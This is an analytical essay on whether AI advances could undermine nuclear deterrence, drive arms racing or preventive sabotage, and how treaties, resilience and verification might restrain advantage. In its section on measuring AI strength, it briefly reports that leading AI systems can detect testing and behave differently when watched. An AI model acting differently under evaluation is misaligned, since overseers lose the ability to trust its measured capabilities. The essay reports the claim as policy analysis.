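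The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. Pimpale describes how the defender would gain the advantage if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold cut, however, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

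Even a tenfold cost cut looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, 31 to 51 percent of the original total would remain. To reach 10 percent, AI would also have to remove more than two-thirds of the remainder, which includes materials and welding as well as office work. Pimpale also assumes the rival's costs stay the same. If China got equally good engineering models nine months later, its missiles and decoys would become cheaper too.

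### Submarines

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined each part of a first strike. They take the threat from AI seriously but think deterrence will probably survive it.

Submarines are the hardest targets because radar barely penetrates seawater and background noise hides their sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could make the attack a disaster.

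In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics as ways to find submarines. The only real improvement, an incremental one, came from using AI to process data from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find now.

Pimpale is less confident. Radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface in some conditions, and certain lasers might find a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow it. But *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that states can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines from anything sent to hunt them.

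According to International Security, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this advantage never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. An attacker with nuclear warheads doesn't need a truck's exact position, because it can bombard the surrounding area. If the truck drives at speed *v* and the attacker's information is *t* hours old when the warhead arrives, the truck could be anywhere within an area of up to

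π(*vt*)²

A target moving at 60 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometers after ten minutes, compared with about 3 after one minute. Better AI could therefore help an attacker a great deal by processing satellite images sooner. But the target can also keep moving during the missile's flight, which widens the area further unless the attacker can correct the missile's course on the way. Pimpale says a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes.

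The defender has simple countermeasures. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, though roads limit where it can go. Crews can also move under cloud cover, build decoys or stretch netting over roads, as Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites.

The Iran war is a partial test of whether AI could help a country disarm an opponent. Nine months of AI-assisted targeting did not stop Iranian attacks. The comparison is loose because American forces were not using nuclear weapons, but a nuclear first strike would have only minutes to destroy the opponent's ability to retaliate.

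### Missile defense

A defense that stopped 90 percent of the surviving missiles would make up for many failures in a first strike. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 single-warhead launchers, such a defense would raise the chance that no warhead got through from 13 to 82 percent.

Current defenses are far from that against a large attack. They would have less than half an hour to detect missiles, tell warheads from decoys and hit targets moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help recognize decoys, but it would need reliable data on what they look like, and rivals could disguise their decoys in tests.

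Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders intercepted about 99 percent of some 300 weapons. But more than half of the weapons were drones, which are much slower than long-range missiles. Even at 99 percent, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. Interceptors in orbit are also limited because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

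A state could also get around a rival's nearly perfect shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory.

### Command networks

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks. Even delaying the order could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. Fearon proposes disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks and using printed random codes for messages.

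Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to fire back if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders stopped responding.

### Geist on data and deception

Finding everything at once would depend on sensor fusion, the combining of many incomplete signals into one picture. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more data and computing power cannot guarantee a correct picture. Lin (2025) gives two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

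One problem is that the data may be false. An analyst needs some theory of which reports to trust, and more reports of the same doubtful quality cannot prove that theory right. The other is computational complexity. Each new signal has to fit with all the others, and the work can grow faster than the available computing power. If two satellites each photograph 20 identical trucks an hour apart, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the trucks between the images. Good algorithms can handle two images, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for three or more.

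Lin notes that these limits apply to the worst cases. Many real searches may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough for an ordinary battle. Winter-Levy also hesitates to call the problem impossible for very advanced AI. Geist's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a perfect first strike is possible than to doubt that AI will find more launchers.

Geist's case is stronger because the defender can use deception to make the search harder. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, according to Karadeniz (2025), Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them, while the attacker has to guess. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons, since an attacker could use one to hide its preparations.

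### What deterrence leaves exposed

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that if deterrence holds, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. But a leader could still gain a lot without doing so.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others rely on their own conventional forces or on an ally's promise to defend them, and in Fearon's auction an ally may not bid as high for someone else's territory as for its own. None of the five countries that the United States singled out in its November chip rule has nuclear weapons.

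Nuclear weapons also do little to protect interests that aren't vital. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent attacks that they failed to prevent:

- Ukraine struck targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces.
- Iran and its allies repeatedly attacked Israel.
- India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025.

These cases fit Fearon's argument, because none of the attackers was close to conquering a nuclear state. But they show how much force an attacker can use short of conquest. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, if that power cared less about the territory than the attacker did.

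Nuclear weapons protect markets and networks even less. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, but they have not stopped the United States from restricting Chinese access to chips since 2022. A threat to start a nuclear war over cloud computing would not be believable. A leader could also take over export markets, read a rival's messages or set technical standards without giving the rival a plausible reason to use nuclear weapons.

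### Why partial gains can drive arms racing

Strategists disagree about the value of destroying most of an enemy's arsenal. Many scholars think it makes little difference, because even a tenth of Russia's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long favored limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing 20 cities is much worse than losing two. In the auction, less damage means a smaller *L*, so an imperfect first strike combined with an imperfect defense could still give a leader some coercive leverage.

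The other side has reason to respond long before its whole arsenal is at risk. Suppose it wants an average of 20 launchers to survive. If the attacker can destroy each launcher with probability *p*, it needs 20 ÷ (1 − *p*) launchers:

| Attacker's success rate per launcher | Launchers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 200 |
| 95% | 400 |
| 99% | 2,000 |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 95 percent, it still has almost no chance of destroying all 200, but the defender has to build twice as many for the same number to survive on average. Higher success rates also make arsenal cuts riskier. At 99 percent, reducing an arsenal from 200 launchers to 50 raises the chance of losing them all from 13 to 61 percent. For this reason, Lieber and Press warn that arms control agreements could be dangerous if they cut only nuclear weapons.

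The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) counts more than 5,200 Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons and expects China's buildup alone to raise the total to at least 6,100 by 2035. China has other reasons to expand its arsenal, so these figures are not evidence that AI is causing the buildup. But fear that AI will improve American targeting would give China another reason to expand.

The danger depends partly on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals would notice thousands of new ocean sensors or interceptors, but might not notice software that got more out of existing satellite images. A state that can't see the improvement may assume the worst. It might disperse its weapons, let junior officers launch them, or prepare to launch on warning of an attack, all of which raise the risk of an accident. Some governments might consider attacking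 rivals' AI projects.

A leader could also overestimate its own abilities. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported finding every Chinese weapon. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that people often expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction.

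Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, though evidence is still scarce. If that is right, the most dangerous automation may come from countries with small or exposed arsenals. These countries would have the strongest reasons to speed up their response, and they might have the least reliable AI.

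## How rivals respond when they cannot measure the gap

A government cannot measure a rival's AI the way it can count missile silos in satellite photographs, so it has to guess how far behind it is and how long it has before the gap becomes dangerous. Its leaders may be just as ready to act on that guess if it is wrong.

### Why AI strength is hard to observe

Some of a rival's AI effort is visible. Large data centers use a lot of electricity, and a few companies make most of the advanced chips, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a country has. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues why even an exact count of chips would not reveal a country's strength:

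- A country may control chips in data centers outside its borders.
- The same chips can serve civilian customers or armed forces, and an observer outside the building probably can't tell which.
- Better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

Outsiders' estimates can also be far off, as they were for the training compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

It is also hard to tell what a model can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe current tests of AI as imprecise and often wrong. They add that leading systems can frequently detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even a spy who stole a rival's test results might therefore misjudge what its models can do. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations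 in ASI Deterrence* that it is much easier to spy on today's systems than to predict the effects of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a technology with no precedent.

James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" showed how uncertainty about strength can cause a war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.6 from a war. No division of the prize gives both of them 0.6, so at least one prefers to fight. If they agreed on the odds, their expected gains from war would add up to only 0.8, and they could find a division that both preferred.

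Rivals could try to agree on their odds in a conflict by comparing their forces, but each has reasons to exaggerate some strengths and hide others. Cyberweapons are especially hard to reveal, because a state that proves it can break into a rival's air defenses also shows the rival that it has a vulnerability to fix.

### Ambiguity and speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the "pre-AGI zone," the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. The argument builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't be sure its purpose is defensive, so they assume the worst and arm too. Kreps's example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

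Kreps therefore thinks that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly, provided the main governments and companies can follow one another's progress through information such as published test results and figures on computing power. AGI might then help prevent crises. For example, a government planning a blockade could use it to forecast how the other side would interpret the move, and if both governments' forecasts roughly agreed, they would be less likely to misread each other.

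Brundage argues in a separate chapter that speed itself creates the danger. Competing companies cut corners on safety, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

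Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure. One possible result is a "flash war," in which automated systems react to one another so fast that they do serious damage before people understand what is happening. The term comes from the 2010 stock market "flash crash." The superpowers took years to develop hotlines and stable ideas about deterrence, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

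Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The argument about speed depends on how much a race would raise the yearly risk of war, which nobody knows. If the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and the risk of war is 2 percent each year, the total risk is about 33 percent. A race that shortened the period to five years would lower the total only if the yearly risk stayed below about 7.8 percent, almost four times the original 2 percent.

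Kreps's case also depends on openness, but a race gives each side reasons to hide its progress. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses its work while its rival keeps secrets may be at a disadvantage, and suggests that states could become more open in small, verifiable steps. If they refused, a faster race would increase the dangers that Brundage describes without removing the ambiguity. Mitre and Predd think nobody may be able to tell when a system has crossed the AGI threshold, so it is also unclear when the ambiguous period would end.

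### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders think it can do. Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe. Fearon may be right that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, but a government that expects a rival to overcome it soon might still launch a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be in a worse position later. It might target data centers, chip factories, power lines or researchers.

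Mistaken or differing beliefs can also keep the peace. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, because they expect to copy the technology and use it better. They would then want to spy on American laboratories but have less reason to sabotage them, since sabotage could destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

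Michael Mazarr of RAND finds little sign so far that either government expects a sudden defeat. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports indicate Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

How people talk about the race could change this. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but the US government has less influence over the discussion than companies seeking investment. Chinese leaders could interpret claims that American executives make to raise money as threats. Amadori and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who contends that there was no real race between the United States and China, and that private American organizations had promoted the idea to attract resources and justify lighter regulation.

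*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. States that were behind often started a conflict near the end of the game to keep a rival from making its dominance and values permanent, even when the rival had put great effort into safety. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because the players risked no real losses and had come to play a game about AI that transforms the world. Still, it suggests that making AI safe would not by itself reassure a rival who fears the people controlling it.

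### Why a state may fight before it falls behind

Better information can correct false beliefs, but it cannot solve a commitment problem. Fearon also described this problem in 1995, and Robert Powell developed the idea in his 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem." A rising state may want to promise not to exploit its future power, but the declining state has no reason to believe the promise if nothing will force the rising state to keep it. The danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and rapid.

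Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. The declining state loses 0.1 per period from war, and its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 if it waits until the second period to fight.

| Chance of winning now | Value of war now | Value of the best credible peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4 | 1 + (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.2 | War |
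| 0.6 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 | 1 + (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.2 | Peace |

The rising state can give at most all of today's prize today, which is worth 1. It can promise a generous share tomorrow, but by then it will have to offer only 0.2, because that is all the declining state could gain by fighting. In the first row, receiving 0.75 in each period would be worth 1.5 to the declining state, which is more than it would get from war. The rising state would also prefer this division to war if it had the same costs of war. They fight only because the declining state cannot rely on receiving the second share.

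War is better for the declining state only if its current chance of winning is above 0.7. China, the state more likely to fall behind in AI, might not be that confident of beating the United States.

Uncertainty can make peace more likely. The state in the earlier example, with a 0.8 chance of winning now, may not know whether its rival's AI program will succeed. If the program fails, the chance stays at 0.8 and peace is worth 1.7. If it succeeds, peace is worth 1.2. War is worth 1.4, so it is the better choice only if the state thinks success is more than 60 percent likely. Clear evidence that the program was working could therefore cause an attack that ambiguity had prevented, which complicates Kreps's case for openness.

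Rivals also have little reason to fight over a temporary lead, but a strong reason if they expect permanent inferiority. With ten periods instead of two, and the shift still coming after the first, a state with a 0.6 chance of winning now would expect 5.0 from war and only 2.8 from peace. A higher cost of war makes fighting less attractive. If war cost 0.5 per period, even the state with a 0.8 chance would expect only 0.6 from fighting over two periods, compared with at least 1 from peace. A rival with a secure second strike would raise the cost far more than that.

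Delaney applies the problem to the United States and China. It is hard to imagine a promise that Washington could make before gaining a decisive strategic advantage that would still bind it afterward, because normal international pressure would no longer work. The problem is milder if the United States gains only coercive leverage, because breaking a promise could still lose it trading partners and allies it needs, or lead China to retaliate. Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might decide that disempowering China wasn't worthwhile.

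### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to a dangerous lead with sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable its projects, which should deter it from trying. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the situation states will be in by default and as something governments should make more stable.

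Delaney lists the forms that sabotage could take, from least to most severe:

1. cyberattacks on data centers and training runs
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
3. assassinations of leading researchers
4. missile strikes with conventional warheads
5. nuclear strikes, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics over a wide area

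Delaney writes that MAIM can work as described only if China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China acts on that fear, and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these conditions probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, with the second and third each conditional on the earlier ones, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show that conditions can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all hold.

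### Sabotage when nobody has broken a limit

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance, but they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." These are different triggers for sabotage. If only an attempt to build superintelligence provokes it, a state can gain a great deal from weaker AI without being sabotaged. If any large disadvantage is enough, China might already have grounds to attack over the American lead in computing capacity, which no agreement forbids.

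A leader can also advance in steps too small to provoke anyone, which Delaney calls "salami-slicing." If it adds 5 percent to its computing power every month, for example, its capacity nearly doubles in 14 months. People often suggest drawing the line where AI starts to speed up its own development, but that change may be gradual too. In October and November 2026, Google DeepMind gave rather different impressions of whether it had happened there, so a foreign intelligence service would have trouble dating it.

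Delaney's article, drawing on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, gives two answers to this objection. A vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than if it knew nobody would shoot. The attacker can also reveal its limits gradually, beginning with small cyberattacks that leave time to negotiate.

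The second answer works only if the victim knows who attacked and why. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and an attacker that hides its role well enough to avoid retaliation also keeps the victim from learning why it attacked. The threat is even harder to use against permitted AI. A saboteur might stop a training run by damaging one site, but stopping a country from running millions of copies of finished models would require attacking data centers that also serve banks and hospitals. The victim would probably treat such an attack as an act of war.

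### RAND's objections

In an earlier essay with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, summarized by Mazarr, the RAND researchers argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could also use it to stop the attack, so the threat of attack might make that state hurry to build it. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

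Mazarr also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. According to Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the analogy loosely and that the argument stands without it, which answers the objection to the name but leaves the other objections unanswered.

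Delaney argues that an attacker may not need to hit hundreds of targets, because the chips used for AI are concentrated in a few places. The attacker could also insert malicious code into a model, or merely claim to have done so, and make the victim afraid to use the model for military work. Even a successful defense would take time and money, which might let a follower catch up.

But Delaney also warns that, higher up the list, a Chinese missile attack on a data center could look like the start of a nuclear war, because China seemingly can't carry out a long-range missile strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. MAIM is therefore most believable as a threat of cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would probably delay a rival the least.

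### Three accounts of an AI race

Researchers who have tried to work out how a race would end mostly assume that it leads to superintelligence.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (December 2025) assumes that AI eventually automates most of the research that improves it. The leader's advantage then keeps growing, and the race ends with the leader dominant, with AI out of human control, or with a war between superpowers. War breaks out if the followers can see the leader's progress or predict it well, because they realize that waiting means total defeat. The two-period example led to the same conclusion.

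The model's creators find the future harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, because factors other than access to the best AI would then also shape the outcome. They examine this case, the closest to the gray zone, in less detail.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are really reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even success could concentrate so much power in a few people that it ended democracy in the winning country. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

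| Choices | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each |
| Both race | 1 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is the better choice whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even weak evidence that the rival will hold back would be enough to justify doing the same.

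The result depends on the payoff to a state that races alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports a study's finding that the race to AGI could take this form. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

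Competition over weaker AI seems closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A state that automates its ports and offices can gain a lot with little risk of ending the world, so it has less reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. They say AGI might benefit whichever state best spreads it through its economy, that rivals could probably keep up with gradual military gains, and that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

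Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They also say a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

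| Account | Conclusion that depends on superintelligence | What could still happen below it |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | The race ends in dominance, loss of control or war | Harder to predict, because no single factor decides the outcome |
| Katzke and Futerman | States should prefer mutual restraint to racing | Gradual gains that rivals can match |
| Rendall and colleagues | One state, or AI itself, could rule all the others | Miscalculation, faster automated warfare and fear of being overtaken |

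Of the three arguments, the one by Rendall and colleagues applies best to AI short of superintelligence, because leaders can misjudge the balance of power, or fear that it will shift, however capable the AI is.

### RAND's rideout strategy

Governments that can't measure the gap or agree on when it becomes dangerous can try to make themselves less vulnerable to whatever happens. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, recommends this course for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing military AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to avoid disaster on any path to AGI and leave leaders as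 many options as possible afterward.

In the two-period example, resilience could keep the peace in two ways. The rising state could protect its data centers well enough to cut the declining state's chance of winning an early war from 0.8 to below 0.7, or the declining state could keep its later chance of winning above 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.3. Either change would remove the declining state's incentive to attack early. The two sides don't have to agree on a limit or know exactly how far apart they are for these measures to work, so resilience suits a competition in which neither side has broken a rule.

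Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr also wants better intelligence about rivals' progress and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience can itself be a competitive advantage, because a country that handles AI accidents slightly better than its rivals could build a decisive lead over time.

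Resilience is expensive, and a government has to pay for most of it in advance. Mueller points out that an attacker can choose unprotected targets, and that private companies may resist paying for spare capacity they hope never to use. But most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack others, so they should frighten rivals less than new weapons would.

Defensive measures could still frighten a rival that was counting on sabotage. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want data centers in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and would avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was going on inside. A rideout strategy would do nearly the opposite, hardening and dispersing the same facilities. A government that saw its rival moving the last exposed data centers underground might conclude that it had only a few months left to stop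 the program.

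## Agreements that would restrain advantage below superintelligence

Resilience helps a state cope with a gap it can't measure. An agreement would try to limit the gap itself, but each side would have to see enough of the other's AI to know that the other was complying.

### The verification trade-off

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races cost both sides money. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a state can safely show, no agreement will suit both sides. Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraqi leaders had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also find targets for American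 bombers.

Vaynman and Volpe argue in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems often work the same way, so inspectors must look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection exposes commercial and military secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to control because it has fewer uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe.

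Together, the two problems can rule out an agreement. Suppose a government gains 20 by cheating undetected and loses 80 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors can deter cheating by visiting at least 20 percent of its sites. The agreement saves the government 30 in military spending, but opening every site would expose secrets worth 50, so it will accept visits to at most 60 percent. If inspectors recognize only half the violations they see, they must visit at least 40 percent of sites. If the secrets are also worth twice as much, the government will accept visits to at most 30 percent, which is too few to deter cheating.

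| Military and civilian systems | Value of secrets | Visits needed | Visits acceptable | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 50 | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| Hard to tell apart | 50 | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Easy to tell apart | 100 | 20% | 30% | Yes, barely |
| Hard to tell apart | 100 | 40% | 30% | No |

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military systems easier to recognize instead of trying to control AI itself. In the example, this would move AI from the last row to the one above. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols for military AI. Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, outsiders could lose access to lucrative markets, and states would help members comply.

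Getting armed forces to cooperate would be difficult. They like commercial models such as Claude partly because somebody else has paid to develop them, and a separate military version would cost more. An army could also cheat by running an unmarked civilian model, such as an open-weight one from a company outside the cartel. Distinct hardware would be harder to fake than a watermark, but ordinary chips would still run the same software.

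Recognizing a military system doesn't limit it, either. The members would still have to agree on what such systems may do or how many each state may have, and the cartel wouldn't restrict economic uses of AI. The United States and China would also have to belong to the same cartel while the United States was trying to keep advanced chips from China.

### Limits on uses and on computing power

Limits on particular uses of AI are probably the easiest to negotiate. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions rules out only the most automated ways of gaining a military advantage. A stricter rule could require a trained officer to spend at least half an hour on each target. A force that wanted to strike 3,000 targets a day would then need 150 officers working ten-hour days, however good its software was.

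Inspectors could check sealed records of these decisions, though probably not during a war. A government could falsify the records or drop the rule with a software update. A country leading in AI might still accept the rule because it fears accidents too. It would give up little, since it could keep using AI to expand its economy or find flaws in a rival's networks.

A limit on computing power would close more routes to advantage, because training and the number of AI agents both depend on computing power. It also suits the dead zone better, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without learning what the chips are computing. A treaty could go further than MIRI's draft agreement and fix a ratio of computing power between countries, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships.

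Choosing the ratio is the hard part. If the United States has seven times China's computing capacity and the two agree on two to one, the United States would have to switch off five-sevenths of its chips, or stop adding any until China had half as much capacity. If Chinese capacity grew by half each year, that would take about three years. A leader has little reason to accept either option unless it expects to lose its lead anyway. In 1922 the United States gave up a chance to build the world's largest battle fleet, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for it, whereas American AI companies have not been reluctant to spend.

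A ratio that suited the leader might not last. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio that the Washington Naval Treaty set for their fleet, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Thresholds that tighten over time

A limit on training compute could fall each year to offset better algorithms, since under a fixed limit a party could still gain an advantage by improving its algorithms. An automatic schedule would work better than regular negotiations, in which any party could block a change if the rules required consensus.

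But a falling threshold gets harder to verify. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 in about two years and seven months. Sixteen H100 chips could then complete a banned training run in about a week, and inspectors would have trouble finding so few chips.

The treaty's managers would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, but developers keep their best methods secret. If the managers measured only published methods, the developer with the best unpublished ones could do more than the threshold was supposed to allow. This advantage might give that developer a reason to sign and its rivals a reason to refuse.

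### Shared benefits and a joint project

Guaranteed access to a leader's AI would weaken the leverage the leader gains from controlling supply, though it would not slow the leader down. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Recipients could easily tell whether they were getting the promised access, but they might already depend on it by the time they lost it. The fifteen partner countries that lost Mythos had no copy to fall back on. Giving them the weights would solve that problem, but weights can leak and recipients can remove a model's safeguards. A leader might share its AI to win customers and give other countries less reason to build or sabotage rival systems, but it would give up the threat of cutting them off.

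A joint project would go further. If the United States and China built their most advanced models together, neither would have a better model than the other. Their scientists would see each other's work, but inspectors would still have to count chips to assure each government that the other had no secret project. The country with more chips or better-organized ministries would also gain more from the shared model.

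The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. A leader in AI would probably also insist on having controls in place before it gave up its advantage, and would agree to a joint project only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead.

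### Ways to demonstrate restraint

A leader might reassure its rivals while staying ahead if it could convince them that it wouldn't exploit its position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this. They use "trampling" to mean threatening other countries' survival, and define restraint as deciding not to do so even if AI made it easy.

One method is costly signaling, in which a state backs its promise by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations. The example of tying hands below is theirs, and the other examples are illustrations added here.

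| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public promise to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | Destroying a stock of cyberweapons |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, after making the promise | Paying for foreign inspectors every year |
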